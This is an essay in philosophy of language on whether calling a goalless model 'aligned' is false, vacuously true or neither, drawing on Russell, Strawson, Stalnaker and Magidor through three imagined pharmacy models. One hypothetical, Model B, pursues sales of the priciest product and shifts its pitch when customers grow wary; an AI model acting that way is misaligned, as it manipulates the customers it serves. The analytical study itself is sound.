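# Whether "this model is aligned" is true, false or neither when the model has no goals

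## The claim, the missing goals and the possible verdicts

People call an AI system "aligned" when it fits, in some sense, with what people want, and "misaligned" when it does not. On one common understanding, this means that the system's goals match human wishes. Suppose somebody says "this model is aligned" of a system that, by stipulation, has no goals. The sentence is grammatical and everyone understands it, but the model has no goals that could match what people want. It is hard to say at first whether the sentence is false, true but empty, or neither true nor false. It is also possible that the speaker was not talking about goals.

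Here, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next fragment. Other software uses these probabilities to write whole answers. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes such models as functions with "bells and whistles" and, typically, billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. That description doesn't mention goals, but it doesn't rule them out, just as describing a brain only in terms of its cells wouldn't rule out goals.

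### Thin goals and strict goals

In the thin sense, a goal is a state of affairs that a system tends to bring about, adjusting its behaviour when circumstances change. A thermostat has a goal in this sense because it turns the heating up when an open window cools the room.

Rajcic and Søgaard examine a mathematical version of the idea that MacDermott and colleagues proposed. A decision is goal-directed towards a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, to the extent that one can predict the decision well by supposing that it maximises the score. The standard illustration is a mouse in a maze with some cheese. Whether or not the mouse wants the cheese, its goal-directedness towards it is minimal if it turns left and right at random, and maximal if it takes the uniquely best turn every time.

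On this definition goals come in degrees, so a system with "no goals" is at the bottom of a scale. But a careless version of the definition would give goals to things that have none. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, a stone replaces the mouse. Because the stone cannot move, its actual behaviour is as good as any behaviour open to it, so it would count as wanting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues show that a system cannot be goal-directed towards a utility function that it cannot affect, which may prevent this.

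*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) uses an even looser version of the thin sense. It counts anything that interacts with its environment as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, and this includes a system that classifies images. By that standard, hardly any working AI model lacks goals, so the puzzle about goalless models would apply to almost no models.

Strict notions of a goal also require something mental, such as a desire or an intention, and a thermostat has neither. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) equates goals with "desires for certain world-states". *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman to distinguish desires from intentions. A desire is for a state that an agent may prefer, while an intention is a commitment to a course of action that limits what the agent goes on to consider. Someone who would like to see Rome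 has a desire. If they settle on going in May, and so turn down work that month, they have an intention.

So the same system can have a goal in the thin sense and lack one in the strict sense, and two people who disagree about whether it "has goals" may agree about everything else. In this report, "no goals" means none even in the thin sense, unless a narrower meaning is given.

### Two readings of "aligned"

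In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives an influential definition, calling an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns A's motives rather than its ability. If A goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned. Knowing more would make A a better assistant, but it would not make A more aligned.

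*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) quotes a definition from Ngo and colleagues that mentions goals explicitly, saying that aligned systems "pursue goals that match human values or interests". The two definitions differ slightly, because someone can try to do what another person wants without sharing their ultimate goals, as an employee who works only for the wage does. But both require a system that tries to do or pursues something, and both belong to the goal-based reading, on which "aligned" is a claim about how the model's own goals relate to what people want.

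A model without goals can still have a training objective. Developers adjust a model's weights to improve a score, but Christiano thinks it is a mistake to infer that the model's goal is to improve that score. He gives humans as a counterexample. Evolution optimised them for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that a human is therefore trying to maximise it.

Two of Christiano's remarks suggest different verdicts on a model that isn't trying to do anything. In the 2018 post, Christiano says it "may not be meaningful" to ask whether an assistant is aligned if its ability is so low that it cannot recognise H. Three years later, Christiano told Filan (2021), host of the podcast AXRP, that a system is "misaligned if it's not trying to do what we want it to do". Taken literally, this makes a model with no goals misaligned, because a model that isn't trying to do anything isn't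 trying to do what we want. I would be reading too much into either remark if I treated it as a ruling, since the first concerns incompetence and the second is followed immediately by an example of an AI working at cross purposes to humanity.

On the behaviour-based reading, "aligned" is a claim about what the model does, whatever lies behind it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a common definition of alignment covers an AI's goals, values and behaviours. But scientists still largely don't understand "what, if any" coherent goals or values the leading systems have, so in practice much research deals only with behaviour.

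Behaviour-based definitions differ over which behaviour counts. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as a "propensity" to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. A system can have such a propensity without ever acting on it. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a weaker notion. It counts a system as "practically aligned" if it does not misbehave on any input it will in fact receive, so a system that would misbehave on some other input can qualify by luck.

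Some writers allow both readings. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, applies "misalignment" to failures of "behavior or objectives". Other readings are possible too, because alignment is a relation between two things, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) show in *Position* that researchers disagree about both.

### Presupposition and truth-value gap

A presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted rather than asserts, and it usually survives negating the sentence or turning it into a question. "Ann has stopped smoking" asserts that Ann doesn't smoke now and presupposes that she used to. "Ann hasn't stopped smoking" and "Has Ann stopped smoking?" both still presuppose that she used to smoke. Many ordinary words and constructions carry presuppositions; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists "know", "before" and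 "the" among them. If Ann never smoked, or if the people talking don't accept that she did, the result is presupposition failure.

Suppose someone says "Tom's sister is a doctor", but Tom is an only child. The statement isn't true, but calling it false seems to suggest that he has a sister with some other job. Some philosophers would say the statement has a truth-value gap, which means that it is meaningful but neither true nor false. A gap is different from ignorance. Nobody knows whether Napoleon had an even number of hairs on the day of Waterloo, but the claim that he did is presumably either true or false.

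One well-known definition deliberately merges the two notions. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, it says that one sentence presupposes another if and only if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false. If the second sentence is not true, the first is therefore neither true nor false, and *Two Cases of Deduction with Non-referring Descriptions* (2025) calls such a sentence "gappy". But Bertrand Russell held that sentences of this kind are simply false, and Robert Stalnaker treated presupposing as something speakers do, so a failed presupposition need not affect the sentence's truth value. The definition by negation and questions does not settle this dispute, so someone can agree that "aligned" presupposes goals and still hold that "this model is aligned" is false when the model has none.

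### Three models and four verdicts

Nobody appears to have published work applying presupposition theory to claims of alignment. Research on presupposition and language models has addressed other questions. For example, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) examines whether models notice false presuppositions in what users write. The closest work is Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which objects that talk of aligning a model's goals "presupposes" preferences or motives that language models lack. Fenoglio calls this a category mistake, meaning it applies a predicate to the wrong kind of thing, as "the number two is green" does. However, the argument is based on theories of communication and social norms, not on how sentences behave under negation. From here on, applications of presupposition theory to alignment claims are original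 reasoning, except where a named source makes them.

Three imaginary models help distinguish the cases. Each answers messages for a pharmacy whose staff want customers to get the medicines they need.

Model A has goals that match ours. It works to get customers their medicines, and when the shop runs out of something, it looks for another shop that has it. Model B has goals that conflict with ours. It works to sell the most expensive product on the shelf, and when customers grow wary, it changes its pitch. Model C has no goals. It turns each message into a reply, but it doesn't adjust its replies to bring about any outcome. Most messages ask about opening hours, C gives them correctly, and the staff are content. On a quiet day, the three models might write identical replies.

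Fenoglio would say that all present language models lack goals, as C does. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by contrast, calls the statement that AI can't have its own goals "absolute nonsense". C is a test case, and whether any real model resembles it is a separate question.

On the goal-based reading, "the model is aligned" requires at least that every goal the model has match what people want. C has no goals, so the verdict depends on how the sentence treats the further condition that the model has some. If the sentence asserts that condition, the claim is false of C. If the sentence leaves it out, the claim is true of C, because C has no goal that fails to match. If the sentence presupposes it, and a failed presupposition produces a truth-value gap, the claim is neither true nor false of C. The behaviour-based reading doesn't mention goals.

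| Verdict on "C is aligned" | Reason | Verdict on "C is not aligned" |
|---|---|---|
| False | "Aligned" asserts that the model has goals, and C has none | True |
| Vacuously true | No goal of C's fails to match | False |
| Neither true nor false | The question of a match does not arise | Neither, on the ordinary use of "not" |
| A claim about something else | "Aligned" describes behaviour, training or the like | Depends on that other thing; false if it is C's behaviour |

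Anyone who calls "C is aligned" false has to explain what "misaligned" means. If it just means "not aligned", then C, which recites opening hours, is misaligned along with B, which works against its customers. If it means having goals that conflict with ours, C is neither aligned nor misaligned. "C is aligned" and "C is misaligned" are then both false, and neither lacks a truth value.

A statement of the form "all Fs are G" is vacuously true when there are no Fs. For example, logicians count "all the phones in this room are off" as true if the room contains no phones. If "aligned" means that all of a model's goals fit what people want, then C is aligned by this rule, but only trivially, as a stone is. Worse, the rule also makes "all of C's goals conflict with what people want" true. If that is what "misaligned" means, C is both aligned and misaligned.

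The gap requires a larger concession in logic, that some meaningful statements are neither true nor false. A speaker who holds this view also can't answer "C is aligned" with a flat "no, it isn't", unless they are using "not" to reject the question itself, as in "Tom's sister isn't a doctor; he hasn't got a sister". A safety form with one box for "aligned" and one for "not aligned" would have no correct box for C.

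Under the last verdict, a speaker can call C aligned and make a substantial claim, that C behaves as the staff intend. The same standard applies to B. If customers only ask B about opening hours, B may never misbehave on any input it actually receives, and it would then count as practically aligned despite its conflicting goals. A test of B's propensities would reveal the problem, if somebody could carry it out. The speaker also has to explain what "aligned" means here, because a listener who has Christiano's definition in mind will take "C is aligned" as a claim about what C is trying to do.

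## Whether "aligned" presupposes that the model has goals

The argument for a truth-value gap depends on the premise that "this model is aligned" presupposes that the model has goals. If the sentence only entails that the model has goals, as "Ann owns a spaniel" entails that she owns a dog, then it is false of Model C, which has no goals, and there is no gap.

Linguists tell presuppositions from ordinary entailments by putting a sentence inside a larger one and checking which inferences survive. "Ann hasn't stopped smoking" still suggests that Ann used to smoke, but "Ann doesn't own a spaniel" doesn't suggest that she has a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this survival "projection" and recommends trying several constructions, because some inferences survive one and not another. For example, "the pie is tasty" and "the pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried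 the pie, but "if the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" doesn't.

### Running the tests

| Test | "Ann has stopped smoking": she used to smoke | "Ann owns a spaniel": she owns a dog | "This model is aligned", on the goal-based reading: it has goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Survives | Disappears | Usually survives |
| Question | Survives | Disappears | Usually survives |
| "If" before the sentence | Survives | Disappears | Doubtful |
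| "Maybe" | Survives | Disappears | Doubtful |
| Filter: "If (the inference), then (the sentence)" | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea ..." | Natural | Odd | Natural |

The first two columns of results are textbook cases. The last rests on intuition, and an experiment might overturn it.

On the goal-based reading, "this model is aligned" implies that the model has goals, by presupposing them, entailing them or both. The implication is more than a hint, because a speaker can't take it back by adding "but it has no goals." By comparison, someone who says "Ann ate most of the cake" hints that she left some, but can add "in fact, she ate all of it" without contradiction.

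The negation test can't show whether "aligned" presupposes that the model has goals. Someone who hears "this model isn't aligned" will probably picture Model B, which works against its customers, and not Model C, which recites opening hours. That could be because "aligned" presupposes goals, or because people often say "not aligned" when they mean "misaligned", much as they say "not happy" for "unhappy". A speaker who means "misaligned" is claiming that the model has bad goals.

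Christiano's remark to Filan, that a system is misaligned if it isn't trying to do what we want, is evidence that "aligned" doesn't presuppose goals. Read literally, it means the implication that the system is trying to do something doesn't survive negation, just as the implication that there is a dog doesn't. However, a definition is a poor guide to what a word presupposes. A dictionary might define a bachelor as an unmarried man, yet "Julius isn't a bachelor" normally suggests that Julius is a married man, even though the definition would also make the sentence true if Julius were a woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes "bachelor" in its list of expressions that carry presuppositions, and "aligned" could work the same way.

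If someone asks "Does Ann own a spaniel?", "No, she hasn't got a dog" is a good answer. But "No, she never smoked" is a strange answer to "Has Ann stopped smoking?", and most people would leave out the "no". "No, it hasn't got any goals" also sounds slightly odd as an answer to "Is this model aligned?", though less odd than the smoking answer.

An engineer with no opinion about whether a model has goals could still say "if this model is aligned, we can release it" or "maybe this model is aligned". But it would be odd for someone with no idea whether Ann ever smoked to say "if Ann has stopped smoking, her insurance will get cheaper".

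A defender of the goal presupposition can reply that "maybe" sometimes covers the presupposition too. "Maybe Betty is trying to give up drinking" normally means that Betty drinks and may be trying to stop, but it can also mean that possibly Betty both drinks and is trying to stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, listeners prefer the first interpretation, and studies of processing speed support this, but special contexts allow the second. Perhaps the second is common when people talk about AI models, since whether a given model has goals is usually an open question. This may be right, but if a defender can use this reply whenever listeners don't infer that the model has goals, hardly any result could count against a goal presupposition.

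"If it has goals, it is aligned" doesn't imply that the model has goals. Daniel Rothschild's online note *Presupposition* gives a rule that predicts this. A sentence of the form "if B, then A" is acceptable when the shared assumptions of the conversation guarantee that, if B is true, whatever A presupposes is also true. For "if John used to smoke, then John stopped smoking", they need only guarantee that if John used to smoke, he used to smoke, which is trivially true. The whole sentence therefore presupposes nothing about John's past. The same reasoning applies to "if it has goals, it is aligned".

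But "if Ann owns a dog, she owns a spaniel" doesn't imply that Ann owns a dog either, so this test can't distinguish a presupposition from an entailment. An if-clause about the evidence is more informative. "If the blood test is right, Ann has stopped smoking" implies that she used to smoke, while "if the vet's records are right, Ann owns a spaniel" doesn't imply that she owns a dog. "If our evaluation is right, this model is aligned" does seem to presuppose that the model has goals, unless the speaker is also relying on the evaluation to show that it has them.

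**"Hey, wait a minute".** A flat denial such as "no, she hasn't" usually leaves a presupposition unchallenged, so someone who wants to challenge it has to interrupt the conversation. Potts (2025), in the course handout *Presupposition*, credits Benny Shanon with using "Hey, wait a minute" as a test for presuppositions. "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea Ann smoked!" is natural. But if somebody has just said that Ann owns a spaniel, "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea she owned a dog!" is odd, because the speaker was presenting that as new information.

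The "Hey, wait a minute" test gives some evidence that "this model is aligned" presupposes that the model has goals, though the test is loose. "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea it had goals!" sounds like a natural reply to the sentence, and Fenoglio's objection to talk of aligning a model's goals is much the same protest. But "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea anyone had tested it!" sounds just as natural, and the sentence surely doesn't presuppose that anyone has tested the model.

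Potts warns that the projection tests have the form "if this is a presupposition, it survives", so strictly, they can only rule candidates out. For example, "Sam didn't see Joan, who works in accounting" still implies that Joan works in accounting, but many linguists wouldn't call that a presupposition. Potts does allow treating survival as evidence for a presupposition, as part of a larger argument that uses a wide range of data. For "aligned", the data has to include sentences that have nothing to do with AI.

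### Wheels, verbs and chatbots

Potts's handout uses the word twice for things without goals. One use is "The front wheel was misaligned", in a survey of how people understand "the". The other is a technical definition in which a verb such as "know" is aligned if the speaker and the person spoken about have the same attitude to what follows it. Translators also talk of aligning a text with its translation, sentence by sentence. No listener would object to these uses by saying they had no idea that wheels, verbs or sentences had goals. So "aligned" doesn't always presuppose goals.

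One reply is that "aligned" has several senses, and that the sense used for AI systems presupposes that the model has goals. The sentence "The front wheel and the chatbot are both aligned" gives this some support, because it sounds like a joke, as we would expect if the two uses had different meanings.

But "the chatbot's goals and its behaviour are both aligned" sounds natural, and researchers do use the word for behaviour alone, without requiring the model to have goals. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes "Alignment as Fine-Tuning", a conception on which a language model is aligned if its observable behaviour fits what users or developers want. People who use the word this way may speak of aligning a vision model so that it describes pictures accurately. Großmann mentions an even broader use, in which behaviour counts as misaligned because it harms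 individuals or society.

Perhaps, then, "aligned" has a single sense when people apply it to AI, roughly that some feature of the system matches what people want, and context determines which feature. The word then presupposes only that the system has that feature. "This model is aligned" would presuppose goals in a conversation about goals, but only behaviour in a conversation about behaviour, and C has plenty of behaviour. This seems more plausible than a separate sense for every research programme, and it explains why the tests give clear results only when one has the goal-based reading firmly in mind.

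"The model's goals are aligned with ours" almost certainly presupposes that the model has goals, because of the possessive phrase "the model's goals". In the same way, "my dog is outside" presupposes that the speaker has a dog. The presupposition remains when "if" or "maybe" is added. Someone who says "if the model's goals are aligned with ours, we can release it" still assumes that the model has goals. It is less clear whether "this model is aligned" presupposes goals, since it doesn't mention them.

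### What words presuppose and what speakers presuppose

On one view, a presupposition is part of a word's meaning. Rothschild sets out how this works for "John stopped smoking" in a system that allows truth-value gaps:

- The sentence is true if John used to smoke and no longer does.
- It is false if he used to smoke and still does.
- It is neither true nor false if he never smoked.

Under the same scheme, "this model is aligned" would be true or false only if the model has goals. This requirement is called a semantic presupposition, and it belongs to the sentence no matter who says it.

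Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, instead describes pragmatic presupposition, which is something speakers do. To presuppose something is to take it for granted as background information shared with the other people in the conversation, or at least to act as if one did. In the simplest case, this common ground is what everyone in the conversation believes, believes that everyone believes, and so on. A speaker presupposes whatever she believes to be common ground, and she can be wrong about it. Semantic presuppositions could explain some of what speakers take for granted, but Stalnaker treats them as only one possible explanation.

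If two researchers have been discussing what goals a model picked up in training, and one of them then says "this model is aligned", she is presupposing that it has goals. A pharmacist who says the same words after checking a list of opening hours is not presupposing this. Stalnaker's account explains both cases without giving "aligned" two meanings.

Stalnaker's pragmatic account also covers a case that a semantic account handles less easily. He points out that the common ground can include a pretence, even one that everybody recognises as such. Engineers may say that a program "wants" more memory without believing that it wants anything. If they talk about a model's goals in the same way, they can appropriately say "this model is aligned" to each other even though none of them believes that the model has goals.

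If nothing in the meaning of "aligned" requires a model to have goals, Stalnaker's explanation for "know" accounts quite well for why speakers would still take goals for granted. As Abrusán (2020) reports it in *Presuppositions*, when it is in dispute whether a shop is closed, someone who says that Mary knows it is closed invites two objections: that the shop is open, and that Mary is unaware that it is closed. Listeners can't tell which point the speaker wants to discuss, so speakers tend to use "know" only once the fact itself is settled. Likewise, when it is in dispute whether a model has goals, someone who calls it aligned invites the objections that it has no goals and that its goals are bad. A considerate speaker would settle whether the model has goals before raising whether they are good.

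Von Fintel (2006), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, is sceptical of such attempts to derive presuppositions from general principles of conversation, and assumes that particular expressions have them built into their meaning. The evidence about "aligned" is too limited to settle this dispute. But the explanation modelled on "know" shows that "aligned" could lead people to infer that a model has goals without making "this model is aligned" neither true nor false when the model has none.

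### Accommodation

Speakers often presuppose things that their listeners don't yet know. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. If Bob didn't know that Alice had a sister, he usually just accepts that she does. Linguists call this accommodation, and von Fintel describes it as an adjustment that happens "quietly and without fuss".

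The shared background evidently didn't include a sister when Alice started speaking, so adding one afterwards can look like a trick for saving the theory. Von Fintel answers that the background has to include the sister only by the time Bob adds the rest of Alice's claim to it, and that Alice's own words can put her there. Bob hears that Alice is taking a sister for granted, assumes she would know whether she has one, and accepts that she does before he adds the rest.

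Von Fintel identifies two situations in which listeners accommodate a presupposition, that is, accept it without objecting. They may have no opinion and trust the speaker to know, or they may not care enough to interrupt. Both are likely when the subject is AI. A hospital manager who hears from a developer that a model is aligned may come away believing that it has good goals, although the developer never argued that it has goals at all. Abrusán cites findings that some presuppositions are easier to accommodate than others, and that those of words that apply only to certain sorts of thing are accommodated easily. If "aligned" is such a word, the belief that the model has goals could spread without anyone asserting it.

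Accommodation has limits. Potts contrasts "my dog is energetic", which a stranger will accept, with "my giraffe ate my homework", which may stop the conversation. Benbaji-Elhadad and Doron, in *How is presupposition accommodation constrained, again?*, likewise treat it as established that controversial or surprising information is hard to accommodate, although they think standard theory has trouble explaining why. People who study language models disagree about whether the models have goals. Fenoglio and others who have already decided that these systems only turn text into more text won't accept without objection that they do.

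A listener who is unwilling to accept that the model has goals can also keep the conversation going by taking "aligned" as a remark about behaviour. From the outside, this looks the same as accommodation. When the manager nods, the developer can't tell whether she has accepted that the model has goals or has only taken "aligned" to mean that it gives good answers.

Accommodation changes what people assume about a model without changing the model itself. If everyone in the pharmacy comes to believe that Model C has goals, nobody will reject what a speaker presupposes by calling it aligned, and in that sense there will be no presupposition failure. But C still won't have any goals, so on the semantic account "C is aligned" will remain neither true nor false, even though nobody notices a problem.

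### Being an agent or having goals

Instead of presupposing that the model has goals, "aligned" might presuppose that the model is a certain kind of thing, namely an agent. A similar question arises about category mistakes such as "the number two is green". One of several competing theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* is that these sentences sound odd because a presupposition fails. Philosophers of language who accept this theory disagree about which presupposition it is.

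Nicholas Asher holds that the presupposition concerns a general type. On his account, a speaker's mental dictionary places everything in a hierarchy of types, and "is green" requires a physical object. Ofra Magidor thinks the presupposition is more specific, so that "is green" presupposes that its subject has a colour, and "is prime" presupposes that its subject is either prime or composite (a composite number, like six, is a product of smaller whole numbers).

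The two views agree in ordinary cases, because everyone assumes that coloured things are physical and that only numbers are prime or composite. To find a case where they differ, Magidor (2016), in *Response to Abrusán, Shaw, and Elbourne*, imagines a mathematician who explains that polynomials, expressions such as x² + 1, can also be prime or composite. When the mathematician then says that a particular polynomial is prime, the remark sounds fine, even though nobody in the conversation has started to think that polynomials are numbers. If "prime" presupposed that its subject is a number, the remark should still sound odd, and listeners couldn't accommodate the presupposition, because they still assume that polynomials aren't numbers.

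Asher's side could loosen the requirement from numbers to mathematical objects. But 2.145 is a mathematical object, so "2.145 is prime" should then sound fine, and it sounds odd. The looser requirement might also be too strict, if some expert found a use for "prime" outside mathematics.

A parallel for alignment needs something that has goals but that everyone in the conversation agrees is not an agent. Imagine a heating engineer who says, "Not only agents have goals. This thermostat isn't an agent, but it has the goal of keeping the ward at 20 degrees. The nurses want that temperature, so the thermostat is aligned." A listener may find this an odd way to talk about heating, but the last step follows naturally enough from the rest. If "aligned" presupposed an agent, that step should sound wrong, because the engineer has just said that the thermostat isn't one.

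A program can also be an agent without having goals. Software developers use "agent" for a program that carries out a series of actions with little supervision, and one could write an agent that picks every action at random. It would have no goals, even in the thin sense, and on the goal-based reading, calling it aligned would be as odd as calling 2.145 prime. Being an agent therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for it to make sense to call something aligned, and having goals is the better candidate for what "aligned" presupposes. If one defines an agent as anything that has goals, the two presuppositions are the same.

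Magidor's examples suggest that "aligned" may presuppose more than that the model has goals. "Prime" presupposes that its subject falls somewhere in a range of alternatives, and a model with goals may still fall outside the range for "aligned". Suppose a program's only goal is to keep a list of its own file names in alphabetical order, and nobody cares whether the list is in order. It still seems strange to ask whether the program is aligned. Perhaps "aligned" presupposes that the model has goals that bear on what people want. Model C fails this condition too, so the refinement doesn't affect its case.

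Asher and Magidor also disagree about what decides whether the presupposition is satisfied. Asher says it is the lexicon, the stock of words and their meanings. But "the thing I am thinking about is green" is odd if the speaker is known to be thinking of a number and ordinary if the speaker is known to be thinking of a table, though the words mean the same in both cases. Word meanings alone also can't settle whether "the system in the next room is aligned" is odd. Magidor holds, much as Stalnaker does, that it depends on what the people in the conversation take for granted about the thing.

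On this answer, whether "this model is aligned" sounds odd is evidence about the audience's assumptions, but very little evidence about the model. Magidor illustrates this with "space-time is curved", which was true all along but would probably have sounded like nonsense before the theory of relativity. In the same way, "this model is aligned" may sound confused to an audience convinced that language models have no goals, but it is true if the model does have goals and they match what people want. An audience that believes C has goals will hear nothing odd in "C is aligned".

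Magidor also notes that such oddness comes in degrees. "This rock is thinking about the theory of relativity" sounds odd, but the same sentence about a number sounds worse, and Magidor explains the difference by how easily a listener could accommodate the presupposition. Sentences about alignment vary in the same way. "This chatbot is aligned" sounds normal, "this spreadsheet is aligned" sounds slightly odd unless it is about the columns, and "this stone is aligned" makes people wonder what the speaker means.

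### How strong the case is

There is a moderately good case that "aligned" presupposes that the model has goals when the word is about goals, but no such case when it is about behaviour. People who use "aligned" to talk about a model's goals normally take it for granted that the model has some. This is best understood as Stalnaker's kind of presupposition with Magidor's kind of content. The case that the presupposition is part of the word's meaning is weaker, because the results with "if" and "maybe" are doubtful and the same word can naturally describe behaviour.

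The moderate conclusion isn't enough to establish a truth-value gap. Magidor accepts presuppositions of this kind and still holds that a sentence is true or false when they fail. A speaker can also take Christiano's definition literally and use "aligned" to assert, rather than presuppose, that the model is trying to do what people want. For that speaker, "C is aligned" is simply false.

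## Readings that make the claim false, and one that makes it true

If "this model is aligned" asserts that the model has goals and that they are good, it is false of Model C, the goalless pharmacy model. Bertrand Russell's analysis of sentences about things that don't exist explains why the claim is false rather than neither true nor false. But a small change in wording makes it true of C.

### The King of France

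In *On Denoting* (1905), Russell discussed the sentence "the present King of France is bald". France was a republic, so it had no king. If you listed everything that is bald, and then everything that isn't, the King of France wouldn't be on either list. Yet logic seems to require that either he is bald or he isn't.

Russell's solution was that a phrase like "the present King of France" has no meaning by itself. Only the whole sentence has a meaning, and it makes three claims:

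- There is at least one present King of France.
- There is at most one.
- Whoever is the present King of France is bald.

In modern symbols, with K for "is a present King of France" and B for "is bald", this becomes

∃x(Kx ∧ ∀y(Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx)

Here ∃x means "there is something, x, such that", ∀y means "for everything, y", ∧ means "and", and → means "if ... then". The middle part means that there is at most one king, because anything that is King of France must be identical to x. Since there is no King of France, the whole sentence is, in Russell's words, "certainly false".

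Russell thought the alternatives were worse. The philosopher Alexius Meinong held that every such phrase stands for an object, even if the object doesn't exist. But then "the round square" stands for an object that is both round and not round. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, assigned empty phrases an object by convention, so that "the King of France" stands for the class with no members. Russell accepted that this might cause no logical error but found it artificial.

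Frege's method would work for C too. We could stipulate that every goalless model has a dummy goal, a utility function that gives all outcomes the same score. But we would also have to stipulate whether the dummy goal matches what people want, and that choice alone would make "C is aligned" true or false.

### The model's goal

"The model's goal matches ours" includes a description much like "the King of France". If G means "is a goal of the model" and M means "matches what people want", Russell's analysis gives

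∃x(Gx ∧ ∀y(Gy → y = x) ∧ Mx)

On this reading, "this model is aligned" means that the model has exactly one goal and that goal matches what people want. This is false of Model C because C has no goals. It is also false of Model B, which works against its customers, but for a different reason. If B's only goal is to sell the most expensive product, that goal doesn't match what people want.

Because the formula requires exactly one goal, it is false of Model A if A has two, even though A's goals match ours. A might, for example, work both to get customers their medicines and to keep their details private. Russell knew that people say "the son of So-and-so" even when So-and-so has several sons, but he thought "a son" would be more correct. Nobody thinks that a second good goal makes a model less aligned, so the single-goal form is a poor definition of "aligned", though it does show how a missing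 goal can make a sentence false.

**Two ways to say "not".** Russell tells a story about a guest who sees a yacht for the first time and says, "I thought your yacht was larger than it is." The touchy owner replies, "No, my yacht is not larger than it is." The guest meant that the yacht was smaller than expected, but the owner took the guest to have believed that the yacht was larger than itself. The readings differ over whether the yacht's actual size is part of what the guest believed.

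"Not" creates a similar ambiguity. "The model's goal doesn't match ours" can mean either of these:

- ¬∃x(Gx ∧ ∀y(Gy → y = x) ∧ Mx): it is not the case that the model has exactly one goal and that this goal matches ours.
- ∃x(Gx ∧ ∀y(Gy → y = x) ∧ ¬Mx): the model has exactly one goal, and this goal doesn't match ours.

The negation in the first formula has wide scope, meaning that "not" applies to the whole sentence, and it is true of C. A negation with narrow scope applies "not" only to the matching. It is false of C because it still requires C to have a goal. Russell can therefore keep the rule that either a sentence or its negation is true, as long as the negation has wide scope. "The model's goal matches ours" and its narrow negation are only contraries, so both can be false, as they are of C.

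Russell's scope distinction explains only part of the evidence for a presupposition. "The model's goal doesn't match ours" usually suggests that the model has a goal, and this may be because listeners hear "not" with narrow scope. But "does the model's goal match ours?" suggests this too, and it contains no "not".

The wide-scope reading can also be hard to hear. Westerståhl, in *Classical vs. modern squares of opposition, and beyond*, considers "Mary's pupils aren't bright". This can mean that none of her pupils are bright, or that some of them aren't, but it is very hard to hear as true just because Mary has no pupils. Even "it is not the case that Mary's pupils are bright" is hard to hear this way. "The model's goals don't match ours" is similar. To say something true about C with these words, a speaker will probably need to add "because it hasn't got any".

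Strawson (1950), in *On Referring*, rejected Russell's analysis, and Russell defended it in 1957.

### Four paraphrases

We can avoid the trouble with two good goals by replacing "the model's goal" with "all its goals". The table compares this paraphrase with three others. G and M mean the same as before, and Tm means that the model is trying to do what we want.

| Paraphrase of "this model is aligned" | In symbols | Model A (good goals) | Model B (conflicting goals) | Model C (no goals) |
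|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model's goal matches ours" | ∃x(Gx ∧ ∀y(Gy → y = x) ∧ Mx) | True only if A has exactly one goal | False | False |
| "All its goals match ours" | ∀x(Gx → Mx) | True | False | **True** |
| "All its goals match ours, and it has some" | ∀x(Gx → Mx) ∧ ∃xGx | True | False | False |
| "It is trying to do what we want" | Tm | True | False | False |

If "this model is aligned" means "all its goals match ours", the claim is false only if the model has a goal that doesn't match ours. A model with no goals has no such goal, so the claim is vacuously true.

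Russell's paper supports both this verdict and the opposite one. Russell reads "all men are mortal" as saying that, for every x, if x is human, x is mortal. So on his principles, "the model's goal matches ours" is false of C, but "all the model's goals match ours" is true.

"It is trying to do what we want" is close to Christiano's definition of alignment. If we treat "trying to do what we want" as a single activity, the sentence is false of C, because C isn't trying to do anything. But that may change if we break the phrase down. "Everything it is trying to do is something we want" is another universal claim, so it is true of C by default. "It is trying to do something we want" is false of C, but it is too weak, because B could satisfy it by trying to spell customers' names correctly while overcharging them.

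### Does "all" require at least one?

"All" has existential import if "all Fs are G" requires at least one F. Aristotle and most of his medieval followers thought it did, and most linguists today agree, according to Westerståhl in *The traditional square of opposition and generalized quantifiers*. Modern logicians usually drop the requirement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* reports that most English speakers tend to understand "every S is P" as requiring that some Ss exist. Writers of logic textbooks usually reply that their notation doesn't have to capture every nuance of English. Anyone who wants the requirement can add it as a separate claim, as "and it has some" does in the table.

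Strawson's *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952) contains a famous example, "All John's children are asleep". If John has no children, the modern rule makes the sentence true, because no child of his is awake. If "all" has existential import, the sentence is false. Strawson thought it was neither true nor false, because someone who says it takes for granted that John has children. "All the model's goals match ours" has the same structure, so we can give the same three verdicts on C.

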